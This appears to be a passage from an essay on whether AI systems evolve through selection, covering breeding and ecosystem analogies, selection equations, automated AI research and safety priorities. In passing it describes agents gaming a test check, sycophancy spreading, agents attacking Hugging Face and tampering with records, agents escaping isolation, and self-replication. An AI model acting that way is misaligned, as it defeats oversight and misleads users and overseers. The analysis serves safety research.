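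The evidence for this is mostly historical. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned by themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand. Hendrycks concludes that competition has been eroding safety. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this history doesn't show that the later systems were more selfish.

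Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, as the power loom presumably was. This broad definition makes it easier to show that markets favour selfish AI, but it makes the conclusion less alarming. Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve seeking power or self-preservation, so those dangers need separate evidence.

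The same appendix rejects the distinction between natural selection and artificial selection by breeders. People who choose AI systems face competitive pressure themselves, so they choose what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would ideally want. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich reject this last step in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals because nobody is choosing which ones breed. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. We therefore can't predict selfish AI from Lewontin's conditions alone. We also need to know who is choosing and what they want.

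Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI is domesticated by this standard, since developers decide which systems to build, release and discard. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with rival models. But a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

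They also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI companies borrow ideas from one another and sometimes replace a whole design at once, and their engineers can partly predict what a change will do. The more foresight guides the process, the less we can infer about it from how wild animals evolved. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't mean the process is safer. Companies can borrow harmful features from rivals as well as useful ones, without waiting for those features to evolve in their own systems.

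### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a position between these two. They separate the breeder scenario from the ecosystem scenario, much as Boudry and Friederich separate domesticated from feral AI. According to The Brighter Side of News, they consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. But they think breeding can fail, and can drift toward an ecosystem.

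Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their reasons. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify it, so no single breeder is in control. Selection also happens in stages. A company may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack. And breeding AI for intelligence may erode people's control over it. Boudry answers that people still do the selecting in all these cases, so none of them is blind evolution. The dangerous scenario could happen one day, but current methods aren't bringing it close.

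In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues add a possible route from breeding to an ecosystem. They argue that a system able to deceive people has leverage over them, which it could use to gain other abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that inherit changes. They grant that the self-replication seen in experiments so far did not come from evolution, but say such replication makes the transition possible.

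Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that this isn't deception as biologists understand it. A moth has misleading patterns on its wings because the genes for them left more copies. Boudry says nothing similar happens to a language model in use, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. In a market, however, its spread can depend on that. If a chatbot that flatters people keeps more users, and the company trains the next version to behave the same way, the flattery has spread because it worked. The people the chatbot misleads suffer the same harm whether or not it has interests of its own.

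The two sides also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. The April article asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the evolution of AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that the routes by which new diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes.

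Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The disagreement is mostly about how close feral AI is and whether selection by people can produce similar dangers without it.

### Whether many selectors are blind

Müller and colleagues say that evolution with many selectors "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved many selectors. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced the old crop varieties and breeds. Because they wanted different things, they bred dogs in many directions. Boudry infers that many selectors make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

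That inference holds only if the selectors' preferences differ on the trait that matters. Buyers may want agents for many different jobs and still all dislike interruptions. If each prefers an agent that asks for permission a little less often, the market will gradually remove the habit of asking, although nobody wanted an unsafe agent. Darwin called this kind of process, in which people choose without intending the eventual result, unconscious selection. He used it as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and selection in nature.

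Such a change can be slow. Let $p_0$ be the initial market share of agents that rarely ask, and let their numbers grow by a fraction $s$ more each month than those of agents that do ask. After $t$ months, their share $p_t$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t.$$

With an advantage of 5% a month, agents that rarely ask would take almost eight years to go from 1% of the market to half of it. With an advantage of 20%, they would take about two years. A weak shared preference therefore leaves time to respond, if someone is measuring how often agents ask.

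Boudry also says that a criminal who breeds AI for attacks is still a breeder, so the harm comes from human intentions. This doesn't reduce the harm, but it means a regulator or court can hold someone responsible, which may not be possible with agents that reproduce without human control.

### Whether breeding for capability weakens control

Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with farm animals mainly because selecting for intelligence, unlike selecting for milk, can help the selected system escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that the danger doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

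Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay any human without having become harder to control. Boudry thinks a desire for dominance would have to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a convenient example for this argument, because playing better chess doesn't help a program mislead its operator or break into another computer. Many of the skills that make a coding agent useful could help it do both. An agent can also escape control without a desire for dominance. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had not gone through thousands of generations of blind selection, and there is no sign that anyone programmed them to attack it.

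Selecting for capability almost by definition raises a system's ability to escape control, but it may raise, lower or not affect its tendency to do so. Animal breeders face the same question when they worry that selecting for one trait will affect another, and they have a way to calculate the answer.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with the equation

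$$R=h^2S.$$

The selection differential, $S$, is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole population. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of this advantage that the offspring keep, on average. The response, $R$, is the change in the population's average. For example, if a population of agents averages 50 points on a test and the chosen parents average 60, then $S$ is 10. With a heritability of 0.49, the next generation will average 54.9. The other 5.1 points of the parents' advantage came from luck or something else the offspring didn't inherit.

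To compare traits on different scales, breeders measure them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals differ. The intensity of selection, $i$, is $S$ measured in these units. Keeping roughly the best tenth of a population gives an intensity of about 1.75 if scores follow the usual bell curve. With a heritability of 0.49, the selected trait rises by 0.86 standard deviations in one generation.

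Other traits change too if the same inherited features affect them. When people select for a trait $X$, the change in another trait $Y$, in standard deviations, is

$$CR_Y=i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_A.$$

This is the correlated response, where $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The genetic correlation, $r_A$, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together.

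Let $X$ be coding ability and $Y$ an agent's habit of asking before it does something risky, which nobody scores. If both heritabilities are 0.49 and the genetic correlation is −0.2, then

$$CR_Y=1.75\times0.7\times0.7\times(-0.2)\approx-0.17.$$

The agents' habit of asking weakens by about 0.17 standard deviations in one generation. These inputs are invented, but they show how a small change in the average can matter more at the extremes. If 2.3% of the agents asked too rarely to be safe at the start, 3.4% would do so after one generation and almost 13% after five at the same rate.

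The five-generation figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the equation describes a single generation. Selection reduces the variation it acts on, which changes both the heritabilities and the correlation. The equation also works best for traits that depend on many small inherited differences, whereas one edit to an agent's prompt can remove a whole safeguard and the next might restore it.

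A further problem is that changes to AI systems aren't neutral on average. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, nearly half of the children could no longer edit code. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that evolution doesn't require genes, allows for this:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,d)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is the trait in each parent, $w$ is its number of offspring, $d$ is the average difference between those offspring and the parent, and bars mark population averages. The covariance measures whether parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The rest of the equation measures how the trait changes from parent to offspring. A safeguard can therefore disappear even if unsafe agents have no advantage, as in the experiments on misevolution.

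A laboratory search that rewrites every child model adds a risk, because each rewrite could damage the model's safeguards. When a market sells more copies of an unchanged model, it changes which models are common, but each copy keeps its safeguards.

### What happens when the search scores safety

A search can counteract the correlated response by also scoring the safety trait. The table continues the same example, but with parents chosen by ability plus a weighted score for asking. It assumes the two traits are related only through what the agents inherit.

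| Weight on asking, relative to ability | Change in ability (standard deviations) | Change in asking (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.86 | −0.17 |
| 0.2 | +0.82 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.51 | +0.51 |

A weight of one-fifth is enough to stop the decline, and it reduces the gain in ability by only 4%. With a genetic correlation of −0.8, though, holding the habit steady would reduce the gain by 64%. Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues therefore depends partly on the correlation between capability and controllability, which neither side estimates. Breeders can correct for a weak correlation with little loss of capability, but if the correlation is strongly negative, competitors that ignore controllability will advance much faster.

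In dairy farming, for example, decades of breeding for milk yield made cows less fertile, and breeders halted the decline by selecting for fertility too. Safety is harder to measure than fertility, because an AI search may produce agents that ask for permission only in situations resembling their safety tests.

A laboratory could estimate the correlation from its own archive by checking whether parents with high ability scores tend to have less safe children and whether safer parents tend to have less able children. It would need to run the same safety test on every variant, including the rejected ones. Nobody can easily do this for the market, because companies keep their development records private and users seldom record how they modify an agent.

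### Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is breeding

Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward the ecosystem scenario and stress that its agents improve their own coding ability. Boudry considers it breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents become parents, and the agents cannot reproduce on their own.

Boudry is right if the standard is who controls reproduction. But Zhang and colleagues controlled copying and still didn't always get what they wanted, since one agent gamed their check for made-up tool calls.

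The Darwin Gödel Machine also differs from farming in that its agents write the changes, whereas a cow can't choose how its calves will differ from it. In the *Hyperagents* trial where agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, they also took over part of the breeder's job. Boudry and Friederich discuss an extreme version of this, in which AI systems direct their own evolution. They say that such systems would no longer be domesticated, but that their evolution wouldn't be blind either, because the systems would choose their own criteria.

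They offer this as a reason not to expect instinctive selfishness. It is much less reassuring to anyone who wants people to remain in control, since people would have lost control even without an ecosystem forming. A developer can tell how far a search has moved in this direction by checking who writes the changes, who chooses the parents, who sets the test and who can end the run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents have taken over most of the writing of changes and none of the other tasks.

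### Whether markets reward alignment

Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are competing to improve alignment. Newer models score better on alignment tests, and competition to release models has given companies a reason to build better alignment tools. Boudry adds that laboratories retrain models that seem deceptive, so deception currently puts a model at a disadvantage. If they are right, market pressure works against the trend that Hendrycks describes.

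Boudry and Friederich support the general point with the history of aviation. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, so an airline with a bad safety record can lose business. Security failures before the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also point out that nuclear power became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

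Both industries are strictly regulated, so they don't show what a market would do alone. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and make their conclusion depend on consumer preferences, regulation and liability. Markets can also punish plane crashes more easily than they can many AI failures, because a crash is impossible to miss and kills the airline's own customers. A company whose agent sends misleading messages may profit from them while the harm falls on strangers. We should therefore expect markets to reward models that behave well in front of their users, but to do much less to prevent rare failures or harm to outsiders.

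The evidence from AI products fits this expectation. Boudry says the pressure to please companies, regulators and consumers has made AI helpful and obedient, but also sycophantic. Hendrycks predicted sycophancy too, because people who judge answers reward the ones they believe, even when those answers are wrong. Users like a model that agrees with them, so a model can become more popular while becoming less honest. Users also don't always wait for safety work, as the downloads of malicious OpenClaw skills showed.

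Rising scores on alignment tests are better evidence, but companies choose and train their models partly to do well on such tests. Falling rates of harm in ordinary use, including harm to people who aren't customers, would be stronger evidence.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether it matters that developers can't see how a model works. They compare AI developers to farmers before modern genetics, who bred crops without knowing how inheritance worked and sometimes got poisonous potatoes. They conclude that this ignorance makes accidents more likely but doesn't make selection blind. In the rejoinder, Boudry uses the same comparison to answer the July reply's point about "phenotypic" evaluation. The comparison is sound, but it supports both sides. Farmers did breed useful crops this way, but they also got poisonous potatoes even though they controlled the crops' reproduction.

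### Laboratory and market side by side

| | Laboratory search | Market selection |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets fitness | Designers write the score, and some fitness is emergent | Buyers, users, developers and competitors, without a common plan |
| Control of copying | One organisation, which can stop the run | Many sellers and users; nobody, once the weights are public |
| Generations per month | Possibly dozens; the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace allows about 160 new variants | Usually less than one for large models, but more for prompts and add-on skills |
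| Size of changes | Mostly small edits to code, though a search could redesign a whole network | Anything from a new prompt to an entirely new model |
| Visibility of failures | Good for whatever the tests cover, and full logs can reveal more | Users notice everyday faults, but harm to outsiders is easy to miss |
| Reversibility | Good until a variant acts on the outside world | Good for online services, very poor for published weights |

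Lab evolution is easier to control, record and reverse than market selection, but its main disadvantage is that it moves faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks. Many shared a parent, so there were fewer than 80 successive generations, but even a few generations a week is far faster than the pace at which companies replace large models.

By the breeder's equation, a search that completes three generations in a week and keeps the best tenth each time would weaken the habit of asking by about 0.5 standard deviations in that week. With the same heritabilities and correlation, a market that replaces its models every four months and keeps the better half, a selection intensity of 0.8, would need more than two years to produce the same decline. A yearly safety review might catch the change early in the market, but it would come too late for the search.

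Market selection can be faster than lab evolution. People can share a new prompt or skill within minutes, and thousands of users may try it the same day. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes a rapid spread of agents from many developers and quotes the investor Rohit Krishnan, who expects a trillion agents "very quickly" if people use them in any meaningful way. A large population gives selection more variants to act on, unless the agents are copies of a few models and their owners leave them unchanged.

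### How each affects the other

The market influences which search methods laboratories use. If two companies run similar searches and one skips a slow safety test, it can produce more variants for the same money. Its customers notice that the product is better, but not that the test was skipped. If its rivals then drop the test as well, competition has selected a less safe search method, even though people controlled every search.

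Hendrycks's objection to the idea of artificial selection is most convincing here. A breeder can in principle choose any scoring rule, but a company that chooses a costly one may not survive long. The objection is weaker when one company is far ahead, when customers demand proof of testing, or when a regulator requires every company to test. The pressure on each company therefore depends on conditions that governments and customers can change.

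After products leave the laboratory, other people select them again in the market. A variant's spread depends on its success across all these stages. Suppose manipulative variants pass a company's safety tests a third as often as honest ones, but users keep them four times as often. Manipulative variants then have an overall advantage of four to three. The company could make its tests stricter or stop treating user retention as a sign of quality.

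That second response matters because companies also study which products people keep using and build the next ones accordingly. If a laboratory includes popularity in the score for its next search, the search can select for the market's preferences as well as the laboratory's explicit incentives, and do so faster than the market would. A tendency to flatter users that might have taken years to spread through product releases could become common within one run.

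Open publication strengthens the connection between lab evolution and market selection. Once an evolved variant's weights are public, anyone can use the variant as a parent for another search, and the original laboratory's records cover only the first part of the lineage. Müller and colleagues' comparison with an ecosystem fits this situation best, although people still start most of the copying.

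It is less certain whether any of these descendants could become feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, says that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there, though some populations have done so. AI systems depend on people even more than farm animals do, because people supply their computers and electricity. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues treat self-maintenance as a threshold AI has not crossed.

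If some systems did cross it, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI that people use to hunt it down. Müller and colleagues give a less comforting example. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life without attacking them.

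Markets are already making AI less dependent on people because customers pay for agents that can work longer without help. A laboratory search could do this much faster if it rewarded agents for finding their own computing power or for continuing to run after their operators tried to stop them.

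## Deciding how much effort to spend

How much effort to spend on these tasks depends partly on how likely open-ended methods are to become a main route to AI capability. They would be a main route if they produced a large part of the yearly gains in the best models. There is strong evidence that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but little evidence that open-ended search accounts for much of it.

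### How far laboratories have automated research

AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports both increases. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Jeff Clune, who introduced AI-generating algorithms.

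The second figure depends on what counts as AI doing the work. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts a task if Claude can complete most of it from a high-level prompt. Scribner reports that, by a looser standard, AI collaborates on 90% of the company's work.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

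Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 has another possible explanation. nostalgebraist, on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when OpenAI introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Few people credited that speed-up to AI agents doing research, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's speed-up could be the same change arriving later. Outsiders can't rule this out, because METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

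### How much of this is open-ended search

An engineer who asks an agent to make a training program faster is automating research but isn't running an open-ended search, because the agent has a fixed task and keeps no archive of varied designs for later agents to build on. Evolution is one of several ways to improve an AI system automatically. Ren and colleagues, for example, list it as one of four methods for improving an agent's prompts.

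Large laboratories use evolutionary search. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its evolutionary coding agent, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by about 1%. Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of more efficient training. But a 1% saving doesn't make evolutionary search a main route to AI capability, and AlphaEvolve optimizes scores that people specify.

A closer case is an automated pipeline that Clune helped to build. It generated its own research ideas, as an open-ended search would, then ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. That is a much smaller achievement than improving a frontier model.

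Investors have also funded Recursive Superintelligence and similar start-ups. This shows that some people find self-improving AI promising, but not that it will work or that open-ended search will be the method.

Anthropic's statement of December 2026 is more informative. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If algorithms matter this much, any method that finds better ones is valuable. But the statement doesn't establish whether people, ordinary agents or evolutionary searches found these algorithms.

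One obstacle is that open-ended search needs many small tests, which can mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. A search that ran only small tests would measure a 10% gain and might discard its best discovery. Davidson thinks such algorithms only slightly weaken the case for rapid progress, because companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months. That argument is about how to interpret past progress, so it doesn't help a search that relies on small tests.

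Time is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more. At that rate, training 80 models one after another would take 20 years. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks because it left its language model unchanged. Training many models in parallel would save time but not money. For now, open-ended search is much more practical for scaffolds and small models than for whole frontier models.

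Laboratories would have a stronger reason to try open-ended search if ordinary automation stopped producing new ideas. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that past attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Open-ended search is meant to find unexpected stepping stones. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. If they make those leaps with ordinary research agents, they may never need open-ended search. It could still become a main route to AI capability, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

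### What a rapid acceleration would change

Chan and colleagues mainly warn about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. AI systems do more of the research, which produces better systems that do even more of it. Improved software can contribute to further research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to manufacture.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same computers can run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.5, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, and progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

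Chan and colleagues cite estimates of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. They acknowledge that the data are limited and that other things could hold research back. For instance, if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the available data suggest that software alone could not produce the explosion.

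In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the process is already well under way. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by the square of that speed-up, which gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas are found first. The calculation starts from METR's disputed estimate of a doubling, so it is no more certain than that estimate.

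An intelligence explosion could make open-ended search more likely, because AI systems doing research could run searches too laborious for people. It could also make such search unnecessary, if ordinary automated research advanced fast enough. Either way, it would leave less time to prepare. If progress were ten times as fast, a six-month safety project would span five years of progress at today's pace.

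Many of the dangers are also the same whether or not AI capability comes from open-ended methods. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, which could happen with or without an archive and selection. Work on that problem would help even if open-ended search never became a main route to capability.

### How much caution the risk deserves

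Sheth and colleagues want safety work to come first, but they are inconsistent about whether it must come before development or only before deployment. Their title says deployment. Their position statement says "before further development", yet they tell critics that they don't want to constrain development broadly. Halting development would also stop the experiments that could measure the risk. Requiring safety work before deployment is easier to defend, since people can still stop a laboratory search and delete its products.

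They also discuss the opposite view, that populations of open-ended agents might learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, which would make the added risk smaller than they fear. They reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not hold elsewhere. Cooperation also isn't always safe. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated well with one another and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

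Ecoffet and colleagues favour early study in low-stakes systems, such as searches that evolve pictures or simulated robots. This work needs few resources and can begin before anyone knows whether open-ended methods will become a main route to AI capability. The main doubt is whether lessons from such simple systems will apply to agents built on language models.

Müller and colleagues would prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That rule can't be used to divide a budget among dangers, because many of them have a catastrophic worst case, including engineered pandemics and AI from ordinary training. Boudry doubts that the danger is near, which is a good reason to postpone only the expensive measures. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on at least one precaution.

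Caution can also delay or prevent useful discoveries. This objection is more serious for some safety measures than for others. If safety tests make a search 20% longer, a discovery that would have taken ten months takes twelve, whereas a ban could prevent it altogether. Chan and colleagues also mention that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

### A simple model of the value of the work

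A rough way to compare these positions is to multiply four numbers:

$$V=P\times A\times U\times F.$$

$P$ is the chance that open-ended search becomes a main route. $A$ is how much it would then add to the chance of a catastrophe, beyond the risk from markets and other methods. $U$ is the share of this added risk that would remain after general alignment work, and $F$ is the share of that remaining risk that the proposed work would remove. The result, $V$, is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

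The table shows a sceptical case and a worried one. All the inputs are invented. The last two columns show how the result changes when a single input in one case is replaced with its value from the other.

| Input | Sceptical case | Worried case | Sceptical result with the worried input, per million | Worried result with the sceptical input, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the route, $P$ | 10% | 40% | 8 | 200 |
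| Added risk, $A$ | 0.1% | 2% | 40 | 40 |
| Share not covered, $U$ | 20% | 50% | 5 | 320 |
| Share removed, $F$ | 10% | 20% | 4 | 400 |
| **Result with no change** | **2 per million** | **800 per million** | | |

The worried result is 400 times the sceptical one. The added risk has the largest effect, a factor of 20, as much as the other three inputs combined.

Suppose the same researchers could instead reduce the risk by 100 in a million through general alignment work. A sceptic would keep them on that work. Someone who accepted the worried case would move them to work on open-ended search, but would change their mind if convinced that the added risk was only 0.1%. Using the sceptic's figure for any other single input would still leave the estimated reduction above 100 in a million.

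When inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the input with the widest range of plausible values matters most. Here that input is the added risk, because there is so little evidence about it. Nobody has measured whether selection favours unsafe variants over equally able safe ones, or how strongly capability and controllability are correlated. The chance that open-ended search becomes a main route matters less, because it can't exceed 100%. Even a sceptic who became certain of it would get a result of only 20 in a million.

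Someone who is unsure of the added risk should use the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that the added risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%, the average is 0.59%, and most of that comes from the 5% case. This approach keeps the sensible part of Müller and colleagues' position, that a grave outcome deserves attention even if it is improbable, while still taking its probability into account.

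The inputs also affect one another. If laboratories began to rely on open-ended search, general alignment researchers would study it too, so the share they left uncovered would probably fall. The model leaves out any benefit the work brings to ordinary AI systems, which may be reason enough to do several of the tasks.

### Which tasks to do first

With a 10% chance that the route matters, a task that helps only on that route must be ten times as useful there as an equally expensive task that helps in every case. Tasks that nobody can do later also deserve priority. The order below is a judgement based on these two considerations and on cost:

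| Task, in order of priority | Value if the route never matters | Cost | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the searches and self-changing agents in use | Moderate: shows which systems need repeated tests | Very low | No |
| Keep lineage records that agents can't edit | High: helps to explain faults in any agent | Low | No: missing records may be impossible to recreate |
| Retest safeguards after changes | High: personal agents already change themselves | Low to moderate, but continuing | Not for agents in use |
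| Isolate runs and control copying and release | High: ordinary agents have got past isolation | Moderate, including delays | No: some releases are irreversible |
| Keep a safety test that plays no part in selection | High: any automatic optimiser can game a score | Moderate | Only until people rely on the results |
| Measure whether selection favours unsafe variants | Low to moderate | Moderate | Small experiments shouldn't |
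| Build searches that avoid forbidden results | Low | Moderate to high | Mostly yes |
| Make interpretability automatic for unfamiliar designs | Moderate | High | Large programmes can; small ones shouldn't |

An organisation can justify the first five tasks without settling how likely open-ended methods are to become a main route to AI capability. For example, a company whose agents edit their own memories needs to retest those agents even if nobody runs another evolutionary search. People who disagree about the likelihood should therefore still agree on most of the early spending.

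Measuring whether selection favours unsafe variants is less useful for ordinary systems, but it would reduce uncertainty about the input that most affects how much effort to spend. Ten searches with matched safe and unsafe variants would cost about $220,000 if each cost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. They would cover only one kind of search, so a reassuring result would need repeating on other kinds, but that is cheap compared with running a large programme based on a guess.

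Work on searches that avoid forbidden results can mostly wait, because few people would use them unless open-ended search became important. The picture benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed is an exception because it takes little enough effort to try now.

Interpretability is the task for which it is hardest to decide how much effort to spend now. Nobody yet knows what designs a search would produce, so a large programme could study the wrong ones. But the research may take many years, and an intelligence explosion might leave only months for it. Funders could pay for a few small projects now, on designs from today's searches, so that some researchers have experience if the work becomes urgent.

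### When to spend more, and who should act

Organisations should decide in advance what would make them spend more, because a laboratory that is winning a race will find reasons to wait. These signs would be useful:

| Sign | Extra work | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model uses a network design or learning rule that an open-ended search found | Audit the lineage and test for new kinds of failure before release | The laboratory |
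| Open-ended searches supply over a tenth of a laboratory's yearly algorithmic gains | Report them separately and admit outside auditors | The laboratory, under rules set by regulators |
| A search keeps improving for thousands of rounds without levelling off | Pay for forking experiments and larger interpretability programmes | Funders |
| Unsafe variants leave more descendants than equally able safe ones | Change the selection rule and repeat the experiment in other searches | Laboratories and funders |
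| A variant copies itself outside its test environment | Stop the run, report the incident and restrict similar searches | The laboratory first, then regulators |

The numbers in the table are arbitrary, but agreeing on rough thresholds beforehand is better than arguing afterwards. *Hyperagents*, whose gains levelled off within a few hundred iterations, would not have reached the third threshold.

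Anthropic's threshold shows how people can disagree about whether a threshold has been met. According to Cotra, the company's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 can't establish whether the true figure is above two. Events are easier to check than rates of progress, so if a threshold must use a rate, its designers should say beforehand what happens when the estimated range includes the threshold.

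Existing measures could also miss a shift toward open-ended search. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. A company could switch from ordinary research agents to evolutionary search without changing any of these figures, so it should report evolutionary search separately.

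Pachocki has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text. Kaplan welcomes shared measures, but notes that this one doesn't capture later reinforcement learning. It also wouldn't capture changes to an agent's scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, improved while their model, and therefore its loss, stayed the same.

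Limits on computing power have a similar gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because capable models may need less computing power than those agreements assume. A reply points out that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more. Even so, a search over scaffolds trains no model, so inspectors looking for large training runs would not find it.

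Laboratories have to act first because they have the records and can stop a run. They can't be the only ones to judge whether a threshold has been met, though, since competition gives them a reason to decide that it hasn't. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on automated research and to consider placing independent auditors inside some companies. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads, requiring some systems to run on isolated networks, and limiting how far capabilities may increase in a given period.

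Sheth and colleagues would make audits compulsory for "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but they don't define that level. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules to companies with the most capable research systems. That makes sense for automated research in general, but a small group can run an open-ended search on a frontier model rented online, as the $22,000 run showed. Regulators could cover small groups by basing some duties on what a search can do, such as reach the internet or release agents that copy themselves, whatever the organisation's size. A student evolving circle-packing programs on an isolated computer would not have to report anything.

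Funders are best placed to pay for experiments whose results help everyone, since no single company gains much from measuring the added risk on its rivals' behalf. Funders should also say in advance what would make them spend less. If several careful experiments found that unsafe variants had no advantage, and leading laboratories still made little use of open-ended search after two or three years, most of the specialised funding should go back to general alignment work.
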